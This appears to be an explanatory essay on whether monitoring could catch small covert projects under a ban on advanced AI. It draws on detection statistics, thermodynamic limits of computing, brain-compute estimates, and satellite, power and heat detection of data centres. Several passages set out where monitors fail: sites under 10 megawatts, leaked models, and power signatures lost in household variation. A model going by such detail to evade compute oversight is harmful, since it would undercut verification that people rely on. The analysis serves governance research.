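# Could pervasive monitoring catch small secret technology projects?

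## What would have to be detected, and how reliably?

Verification is how the parties to an arms control agreement check on one another for cheating, using inspections, satellites, seismometers and declarations. Most of it developed around states and their large installations. It becomes harder if governments permanently ban a technology and the smallest effort that could produce it keeps shrinking, from a national programme to a company to a few people in a rented building. A covert project is an attempt to develop the banned technology while hiding the work from the monitor, meaning whoever runs the sensors, registries, inspections and analysis that support the ban. Whether a monitor with instruments almost everywhere could reliably find covert projects is a question of physics, engineering and statistics, separate from whether anybody ought to build such a monitor or could trust the people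 in charge of it.

One proposed ban is the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's applications in use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of such treaties into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding undeclared computing hardware. They expect the search for undeclared hardware to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. A smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings of its size.

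### Easy nukes

The best-known argument that a ban might have to reach everyone starts from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce, but the imagined one needs no scarce materials. Szilard cannot keep the secret, because other physicists will discover it too. A government can close the physics departments, but it cannot collect all the glass. In the version that Bostrom labels optimistic, the police raid private homes, the state pays informants, and people abandon the cities.

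Bostrom generalises from this to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states acquire far stronger powers of prevention and coordination than they now have. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

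Bostrom asks for policing that stops any individual or small group with "extremely high reliability", because a ban that bound every government and company would still miss what he calls the "apocalyptic residual". These are people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. One form of monitoring he describes is a tag with a camera and microphone worn around every neck, which he thinks is affordable at about $140 per person per year.

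In a 2018 reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he worried that focusing on extreme cases leads to bad policy. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in what small actors can do, because the heavier weapons need big support teams.

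A flat trend doesn't rule out an easy catastrophe. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with what it calls the friendly world hypothesis, and treats the two as ends of a range. It also describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Fire is practically unknown there, but anyone who understood the chemistry could start a blaze that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants' records would show no trend until that day. So Hanson's objection is a reason against predicting an easy catastrophe, and it bears on how much to spend guarding against one, but it doesn't change what a monitor would need if one turned up.

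### Three sizes of project

A state programme employs thousands of people, runs for years and builds specialised facilities. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in 2023 money. A project of that size is hard to hide physically, but the state running it controls the borders, the police and the power company, and can turn inspectors away.

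A firm-sized project has dozens or hundreds of specialists and buys what it needs on commercial markets. It might be a company, or an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s. It has no police force to help it, and the people who handle what it buys and rents may talk.

Monitoring would also have to detect a handful of people with ordinary equipment. Bostrom's example is a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. The equivalent in computing is a facility the size of a single rack of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is unclear whether current methods could detect one.

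Which projects a ban has to catch depends on the minimum project, which is the smallest set of equipment, power, people and time that could achieve the banned thing at a given date. As long as the minimum project takes a national effort, the monitor can ignore projects small enough to fit in a garage.

Every project leaves traces. A signature is a trace that someone can measure, such as heat, a power draw, an emitted gas, a purchase or a pattern of behaviour. The background is everything lawful or natural that produces the same kind of trace. In a search for hot buildings, for example, bakeries are part of the background. External sensing measures signatures from outside, using satellite images, air samples or data from the electricity grid. It covers large areas cheaply but tends to lose small signatures in the background. Internal monitoring measures them from inside, using cameras in rooms,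 chips that report their own use or recorders that people wear. It gets close to the activity but needs a device everywhere the activity could happen.

Two numbers describe how well monitoring works. The detection probability is the chance that the monitor identifies a given covert project before it succeeds. Timing matters because, as Mark Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a regime that finds a forbidden AI training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people or sites that a test wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for suspicion raises both numbers.

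In a country with a million buildings and one covert project, a test that flags 99% of covert projects and 1% of innocent buildings will very probably flag the right building, along with about 10,000 others. Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, even that ratio would allow a false alarm rate of only one in 10,000.

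### How often a monitor may miss

Suppose that covert projects start at an average rate of a per year, independently of one another, and that the monitor catches each with probability d. A share 1 − d of them gets through, so over T years the expected number of escapes is a(1 − d)T. For independent events at a steady average rate, the chance that none happens is e raised to minus the expected number. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

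1 − exp(−a(1 − d)T).

If there is one attempt a year and each has a 99% chance of being detected, an average of one in the 100 attempts over a century will escape detection, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires a detection probability of 99.99%.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, offer a realistic value for a by applying the same formula to secret nuclear weapons programmes, in a model of the race between hiding and finding. They use 0.05 attempts a year, assuming that about ten technically capable states each have a 0.5% yearly chance of starting. From the four clear cases uncovered since 1991, they get a similar rate of 0.06 a year if they exclude the two that began earlier, and 0.11 if they include them. This count leaves out undiscovered programmes, so the true rate may be higher.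 For detection they use roughly 90%, from the modelling standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. That figure is a target for catching significant diversions of material, not a measured success rate against hidden plants.

Biology could produce a very different rate. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2017) supposes that E actors can each end civilisation and that each does so with probability P per year. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate E, he counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) combines that count with a one-in-a-million yearly chance per person, which gives a median of 3.8 years. With 2,755 actors, the median would be 251 years. Publishing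 on genetics is a poor proxy for being able to make a civilisation-ending pathogen, and the one in a million is an assumption, so 3.8 years should not be read as a forecast. Still, E × P gives an attempt rate, 0.18 a year for 180,000 people, that can be used to work out what a monitor would have to achieve.

The chance of at least one escape in a century, by attempt rate and detection probability, looks like this:

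| Attempts a year | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (capable states) | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.18 (trained geneticists) | 83% | 16% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 | almost certain | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If the number of attempts rises tenfold, the share that a monitor misses must fall tenfold to keep the overall risk about the same. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts does fairly well against a few states, but it would have to be far more reliable against Bostrom's residual. If all 8,000 members of that group had the means and each tried once in fifty years, there would be 160 attempts a year, and holding the century's risk to 1% would mean missing no more than about one attempt in 1.6 million.

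The formula assumes independence, which makes it too favorable to the monitor. Allison and Herzog concede that real decisions to seek the bomb are not independent, and neither are the monitor's misses, because a blind spot that lets one project through will let through every other project in it. The detection probability, d, is also hard to know. A monitor could test itself with mock projects, but to be 95% confident that d is at least 99.99%, it would have to catch about 30,000 of them in a row (for 99%, about 300). If there is a 5% chance that a supposed 99.99% is really 99%, the risk of missing at least one project in a century, at one attempt a year, is about 4%, mostly because of that 5% chance.

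### Short projects

So far d has been a single figure for each project, as if the monitor had one throw of the dice. In practice inspectors come back, meters keep running and colleagues fall out. Let h be the discovery rate, the average number of times a year that something would give the project away. Over a short interval dt the project stays hidden with probability 1 − h dt, and multiplying these chances over a duration of D years gives exp(−hD). Hence

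d = 1 − exp(−hD).

At a discovery rate of one a year, the monitor catches 99.3% of projects that need five years, 63% of those that need one year and 22% of those that need three months. To detect a project with 99.99% probability, hD (the discovery rate multiplied by the project's duration) must be about 9.2. That requires a discovery rate of about one every 13 months for a ten-year project, one every 40 days for a one-year project and one every three days or slightly longer for a one-month project.

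*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) works through a case of this accumulation, in which a verifier monitors a known facility's electricity use for signs of AI training. The test examines 300-second windows, and in the relevant comparison an innocent facility triggers it in 1% of them. The best-concealed training runs still trigger it at several times that rate, although a single window is weak evidence. Over the 288 windows in a day, an innocent site would trigger the test about three times and a site with a 4% rate would trigger it eleven or twelve times, so the two become easier to distinguish as the days pass. A simple rule that counts flagged windows gave two false alarms in 2,000 innocent runs after a day.

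A constant h is a simplification. A project may be easiest to detect while it is buying equipment and fairly hard to detect afterwards, in which case extra months add less to the chance of discovery than the formula implies. Independent sources of discovery, such as satellites, tax inspectors and resentful former employees, each add to h. The monitor also needs time to confirm a suspicion and intervene, which must be subtracted from D. If that takes six weeks, a two-month project has to be discovered in its first two weeks or so for the discovery to be useful.

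Small projects may be harder to detect. Fewer people and less equipment leave fewer traces, which lowers h, and if the work is also quick, D is lower too.

### Whether one escape is fatal

The case for 99.99% reliability assumes that a single successful covert project would end civilisation. Bostrom's own examples show that this depends on what the project makes. His five semi-skilled people with a year to spare might make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, which the great majority of cities would probably survive. The same five might instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, and he thinks civilisation would then probably collapse within a few years. Monitoring would have to be far more reliable to guard against the pathogen, even though the team, the time and perhaps even the visible traces are alike. For a worse version of global warming, he notes, it would be tolerable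 to miss a few polluters.

Suppose a society can survive nine escapes in a century but not ten. With one attempt a year, a detection probability of 95% keeps the chance of disaster near 3%. If a single escape were fatal, keeping the chance at 3% would require a detection probability of 99.97%. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos summarises, each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of everyone. The mean time to extinction is still 8,000 years, presumably because each plague also reduces the number of people who could start the next. That would not be a successful ban, but it shows that one escape can fall far short of causing extinction.

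For AI, how much hardware can safely go undetected may depend on how long a rival would need to gain a decisive advantage with it. In *Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, the United States and China place nearly all AI chips under joint inspection. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. They accept missing the other 1.5% because they calculate that a rival using those chips in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they want to finish their work before then. The 98.5% is the share of chips traced, not the probability of detecting a secret project, and the planners report substantial uncertainty about covert projects. Their tolerance is also temporary because, according to Alexander, agreements between parties who do not trust each other become impossible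 once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

Detection can also change the attempt rate. Someone who weighs the odds will try only if (1 − d)B exceeds dC, where B is the value of success and C is the loss from capture, that is, if d is below B/(B + C). If B and C are equal, a monitor that catches half of all projects deters this person. If B is ten times C, the monitor must catch 91%. A monitor that catches far fewer than 99.99% of projects can therefore keep most governments and firms from starting, provided they believe its figures and fear the penalty. For the same reason, weak detection both misses projects and encourages more attempts. Allison and Herzog let the attempt rate rise to as much as four times its base, from 0.05 to 0.20 a year, when concealment clearly outpaces detection. They chose the multiple because it seemed plausible, as they had no precedent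 to fit it to.

Deterrence does not work on people who do not mind the penalty. Bostrom holds that for sufficiently destructive technologies it would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. People who are not deterred can only be stopped by intercepting them before they do harm.

The residual's membership can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. Monitoring harsh enough to raise d might therefore also raise a, and doubling the number of attempts would cancel the benefit of halving the misses. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for its size.

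### Three inspections or seven

Even with estimates of a, h and D, governments would still have to decide how much risk of an escape is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed some right to inspect sites. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley tells it, neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, and each knew that inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and treaty language, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty that the powers signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive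 verification.

A tester could in principle muffle the seismic signal of an explosion, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban took the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test and the consequences for a state that got caught. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training, about how large an undeclared run the monitor must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon. If there is one attempt a year, a government willing to accept a 10% chance of at least one escape over a century can allow its monitor to miss about one project in a thousand, but if it will accept only a 1% chance, the limit falls to about one in ten thousand.

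## What physical traces can no project avoid?

Monitors can discover a project only through the traces it leaves, so a permanent ban must rely on traces that projects will still leave once today's techniques are obsolete. Most of the traces that now reveal projects will not outlast those techniques.

### Conservation, technique and acquisition

Conservation traces arise because energy and matter do not vanish. A building that takes in electricity must eventually give off the same amount of energy, nearly all of it as heat. A plant that enriches uranium must get the uranium from somewhere, and whatever does not end up in the product must go somewhere too.

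Technique traces come from the way people happen to do the work now. Cooling fans hum, fast-switching circuits emit radio waves, and each chemical route to a product leaves its own by-products. A data centre that changes from fans to liquid cooling loses much of the hum but does the same computation.

Acquisition traces are records of orders, deliveries and payments, mostly held by people outside the project. They can be very informative as long as only a few firms make the necessary equipment. But a project leaves them only when it buys something, so hardware it already owned when the ban began produces no new traces.

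The only traces that no project can avoid are those required by conservation laws, and even these can shrink. Every joule that goes into a project must come out, but conservation of energy doesn't determine how many joules a banned technology needs. A fission bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which sets a fairly firm minimum. A biological project can start from a speck of microbes and some nutrients, because microbes multiply. For computing, the minimum depends on how little energy a calculation can use.

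### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, derives the bound from the reversibility of physics at the smallest scale. Two different microscopic states never evolve into the same one, so the present always contains enough detail to reconstruct the past. Erasing a bit leaves it at 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must move somewhere else, usually into the motion of nearby atoms, where nobody can keep track of it. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system might be in, given what anyone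 knows about it. Doubling that number adds k ln 2 of entropy, and adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T requires adding at least kT ln 2 of heat.

A random bit that is uncorrelated with any other bit is an exception, because it can pass into the surroundings and back with no net loss. This doesn't help an ordinary computer. Frank shows that the loss becomes permanent if the bit was correlated with others, and every bit that a computer works out from its inputs is correlated with them. Cooling the chip lowers kT, but the refrigerator has to discharge the chip's heat into a warm room, and even a perfect one would bring the total back up to the room-temperature bound.

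Experiments have confirmed Landauer's principle, including one in 2012 that tracked a microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. According to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, the main objection came from the philosophers Earman and Norton, who argued that the principle depends on the second law of thermodynamics. If so, it cannot be used to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon, the imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. This objection matters for the foundations of physics, but a monitor can safely assume the second law holds.

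Real machines are far from the bound, which applies to infinitely slow erasure. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), experimenters counted single electrons in silicon memory cells and did not reach the bound even with effectively unlimited time. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models standard memory circuits and attributes much of the excess to discharging the capacitors that hold the bits.

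Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a factor of 100,000 to a million per erased bit. The two figures are compatible if the larger one refers to a whole arithmetic operation, or FLOP, which involves thousands of erasures. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip first sold in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

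Carlsmith cites a formula for efficient digital multipliers under which a 16-bit multiplication erases about 2,000 bits. At Landauer's bound, the H100's workload would then need about six milliwatts, compared with the about 100 watts given off by a person sitting next to the machine.

### How far ordinary silicon could go

Engineers will run into other obstacles long before they reach six milliwatts. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the efficiency limit for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Each transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, while the energy for the wires depends on their length and the square of the voltage. They then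 repeatedly drew random values for each quantity from plausible ranges to get a distribution of estimates.

Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Doing an H100's work would take 3.4 watts at the central estimate and between 0.7 and 17 watts across that range. If efficiency kept improving by 34% a year, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports, a 200-fold gain would take about 18 years.

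*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for such circuits, around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, and says that progress is already flattening. That floor would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement on the H100. The paper cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their central estimate works out at about three femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so the sevenfold limit looks too low.

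Both figures apply to a particular technique. Ho and colleagues leave out analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might do better. They also leave out circuits that recover the energy they use.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any. If a machine adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8, it has erased information, because the inputs can't be recovered. If it also keeps the 3, the step can be reversed and nothing has been erased. According to Carlsmith, any computation can be done reversibly with a fairly modest increase in memory and time. The machine stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs in reverse to clear its workspace. Energy use per operation then has no fixed minimum above zero.

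*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that arranging the logic this way is not enough, because the hardware can still waste energy. The circuits also have to move charge gently and recover it afterwards, which takes time. AI might suit these slower circuits anyway, because its calculations divide easily among many chips, so a larger number of slower chips can do the same work with less heat (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In the simplest model, the energy lost per operation is proportional to speed, so ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would finish the job in the same time on a tenth of the power. A monitor would then have less heat to detect but ten times as many chips to trace.

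Reversible computing is a young technology. In August 2025, a test chip from the company Vaire drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Circuits that dissipate less than Landauer's bound exist, but the ones described in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) are superconducting and work at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. According to the same paper, conventional chips would probably not gain much, because they lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and signal repeaters. Frank, who works on Vaire's chips, has said that useful reversible hardware would make today's best devices look primitive. No known law stops the heat per operation from falling below Landauer's bound, but it cannot fall to zero in any machine that has to finish in a finite time.

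### A mind on 20 watts

The human brain is the best evidence that a dangerous AI system could need little computing. It runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature requires a general intelligence to use more power than that. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same figure to show how far current AI is from what is physically possible. The brain isn't at the physical limit either, since one spike from a neuron in the cortex dissipates more than ten billion times kT.

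Carlsmith estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough to match the brain's performance. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), and each receives a spike once every one to ten seconds. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, which is about the speed of one H100 chip. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

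| FLOP per second needed | H100s | Power of the chips | Power at the central silicon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | 7 W | 0.03 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 W | 3.4 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kW | 340 W |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 MW | 3.4 MW |

The range runs from a fraction of one chip to five times the number of chips in Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025. The 10²¹ figure draws partly on Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, and several experts Carlsmith consulted thought that one FLOP would be enough to replace each erasure. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because the brain may not work by erasing bits. He also calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and assumes that somebody has the right software.

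Memory could be a tighter constraint than speed. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-speed memory. If an artificial mind had to keep that much in the chips' own memory, it would need at least 700 H100s, drawing about half a megawatt. Nobody knows whether it would need that much, and language models do a good deal of human work with far less memory.

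Chips already use less energy than the brain for some of that work. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person talking at 200 words a minute uses about six joules of brain energy per word, and language models on H100-class chips now use less. The chips handle many requests together, so the energy needed to move the model's data through memory is shared among them. The comparison also counts all of the brain's energy as energy for speech, although the brain is seeing, balancing and regulating the body at the same time. Comparing a chip's 700 watts with the brain's 20 suggests that a few chips might be enough to run a mind, but that estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of a hundred in either direction.

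### Running a mind and developing one

The brain's 20 watts is the power needed to run an intelligence that already exists. Developing one takes much more, because training a system means running it over and over. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

People learn with little energy and computation by comparison. A human body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years of life. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two average households use about that much electricity in a year. A computer that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the same 25 years would perform 8 × 10²³ operations, which 25 H100s at full speed could do in one year.

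That figure would be a poor estimate of what it takes to develop a mind. Children start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and current AI learns less efficiently than they do. Developers also have to run experiments that fail. A group that obtains a copy of a finished model, however, only has to run it. The minimum project could therefore shrink from a large training effort to a few machines as soon as somebody leaks a model, even if chips become no more efficient.

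### When a trace can be detected

Whether a monitor can detect a trace depends on how strong the trace is at its source, how much of it reaches the instrument, and how much the background varies. Radiation spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its intensity falls by the same factor. A source that radiated 700 watts equally in all directions would deliver 5.6 milliwatts per square metre at 100 metres, and a hundredth of that at one kilometre. Full sunlight, by comparison, delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre.

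Most of a building's heat leaves in air or water, so its signal weakens through dilution rather than by the inverse-square law. Each chip in Colossus uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, so one megawatt runs about 670 chips. A megawatt of heat warms a river flowing at ten cubic metres a second by 0.024°C, while the weather can easily change the river's temperature by a degree in a day.

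Gases thin out in the same way, but how easy they are to detect depends heavily on the gas. A site that emits one gram a second into a plume 100 metres wide and 50 metres high, in a wind of five metres a second, produces a concentration of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Ordinary air contains nearly 800 milligrams of carbon dioxide per cubic metre, so a site emitting carbon dioxide would add about one part in 20,000 to the existing level. If nothing else in the region emits the gas, detecting any amount of it is evidence of such a site.

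A project's electricity use hardly fades as a signal along a cable, but it mixes with the use of everyone else on that cable. According to figures from Pilz and colleagues, an average household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, a little less than one chip in Colossus. If each home's daily average varies by about one kilowatt from day to day, independently of its neighbours, an extra 1.5-kilowatt machine in one home would add 1.5 times the normal variation on that home's own meter. On a cable that serves 1,000 homes, the combined variation would be about 32 kilowatts, and the machine would add about a twentieth of that.

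Averaging N independent readings reduces random variation by a factor of the square root of N. The signal must be 8.7 times as large as the remaining variation to catch 99.99% of such machines while wrongly flagging only one in 3.5 million meters without one. Reaching that ratio with daily readings takes 34 days on the home's own meter and about 93 years on the shared cable.

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows what the home would have used without the machine. In practice some households always use more than others, and no amount of averaging removes that difference. If S is the signal, σ the variation from one reading to the next, and b the variation between the long-run averages of innocent sites, the signal stands out by

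S / √(b² + σ²/N).

As N grows, this levels off at S/b. If b is 0.75 kilowatts, a 1.5-kilowatt machine never adds more than two standard deviations. A threshold at that level would catch half of the machines and, if household use follows a bell curve, flag 23,000 of every million innocent homes. The monitor could instead compare each home with its own past, but then it would also flag people who had bought an electric car.

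More detailed measurements can distinguish sites that use the same amount of power. The test for AI training in a known facility did this by looking for telltale patterns in the facility's electricity use. Those patterns are technique traces and may change with the hardware or the training method. The heat itself can't be used to identify computing, because a watt from a processor warms the air as much as a watt from an oven. At the central silicon limit, a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would give off 3.4 watts, about a thirtieth of what its operator's body gives off. That heat must leave the building, but people outside may not be able to distinguish it from the building's other heat.

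## How well can hidden data centres be found by heat, power and imagery?

Today's AI data centres are far from the silicon limit, and the largest are easy to spot. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 108,000 average households. Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 megawatts, or 85 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

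### Mapping the largest sites

Epoch AI keeps a public map of AI data centres. In early December 2026 it covered 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The map started a year earlier with 13 American sites that had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now estimates the map's share at 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

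The researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or social media, and then look for it in images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse may be just as big but rarely has all three.

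The researchers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Their results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where those existed. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, since they had tuned it partly on the same data, but they expect to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger when they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

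The 46% is not the probability of detecting a hidden site. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, where owners advertise and local governments publish permits, and the average site has 157 megawatts of computing equipment. The missing sites may not be hidden either, because Epoch gives priority to large sites and says it misses many under 100 megawatts. The method works in less open countries when the site is big enough. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a report on Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has some 78,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 7% as much as Colossus 2.

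### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are better for checking claims about a site than for finding one. Both case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cover sites whose locations were already public.

In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free image taken the day before, with pixels ten metres across, shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

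The other case is xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The analyst also inferred that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was about the same size as a neighbouring one of known capacity, which matched the utility's figure. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts where 300 was expected.

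Identifying such features requires images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and identifying the small fans on some chillers requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing all the world's land once would cost about $2.2 billion at the lowest price, which may not buy enough detail. Governments determined to enforce a ban could afford that, but they would then have to work out which buildings were data centres. The Federation's analyst warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without a tip.

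Data centres are easiest to spot in images during construction. A large one typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and free images are frequent enough to follow the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel and the roof. Before the roof goes on, images of the floor may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install. Once the roof is on, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park. Smaller data centres can occupy existing buildings, so there may be no construction to see.

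Permits fill some of the gaps. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. But many local governments put little online. Tom's Guide, in *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town*, notes that a search for "data center" may find nothing because the filings use ordinary terms such as "light industrial". Permits also rely on what the builder tells the local authority, so they are much better evidence about a company that obeys planning law than about a covert project, especially one run by the government that issues the permits.

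### Below ten megawatts

To estimate how small a data centre satellite images can reveal, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. In its test, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

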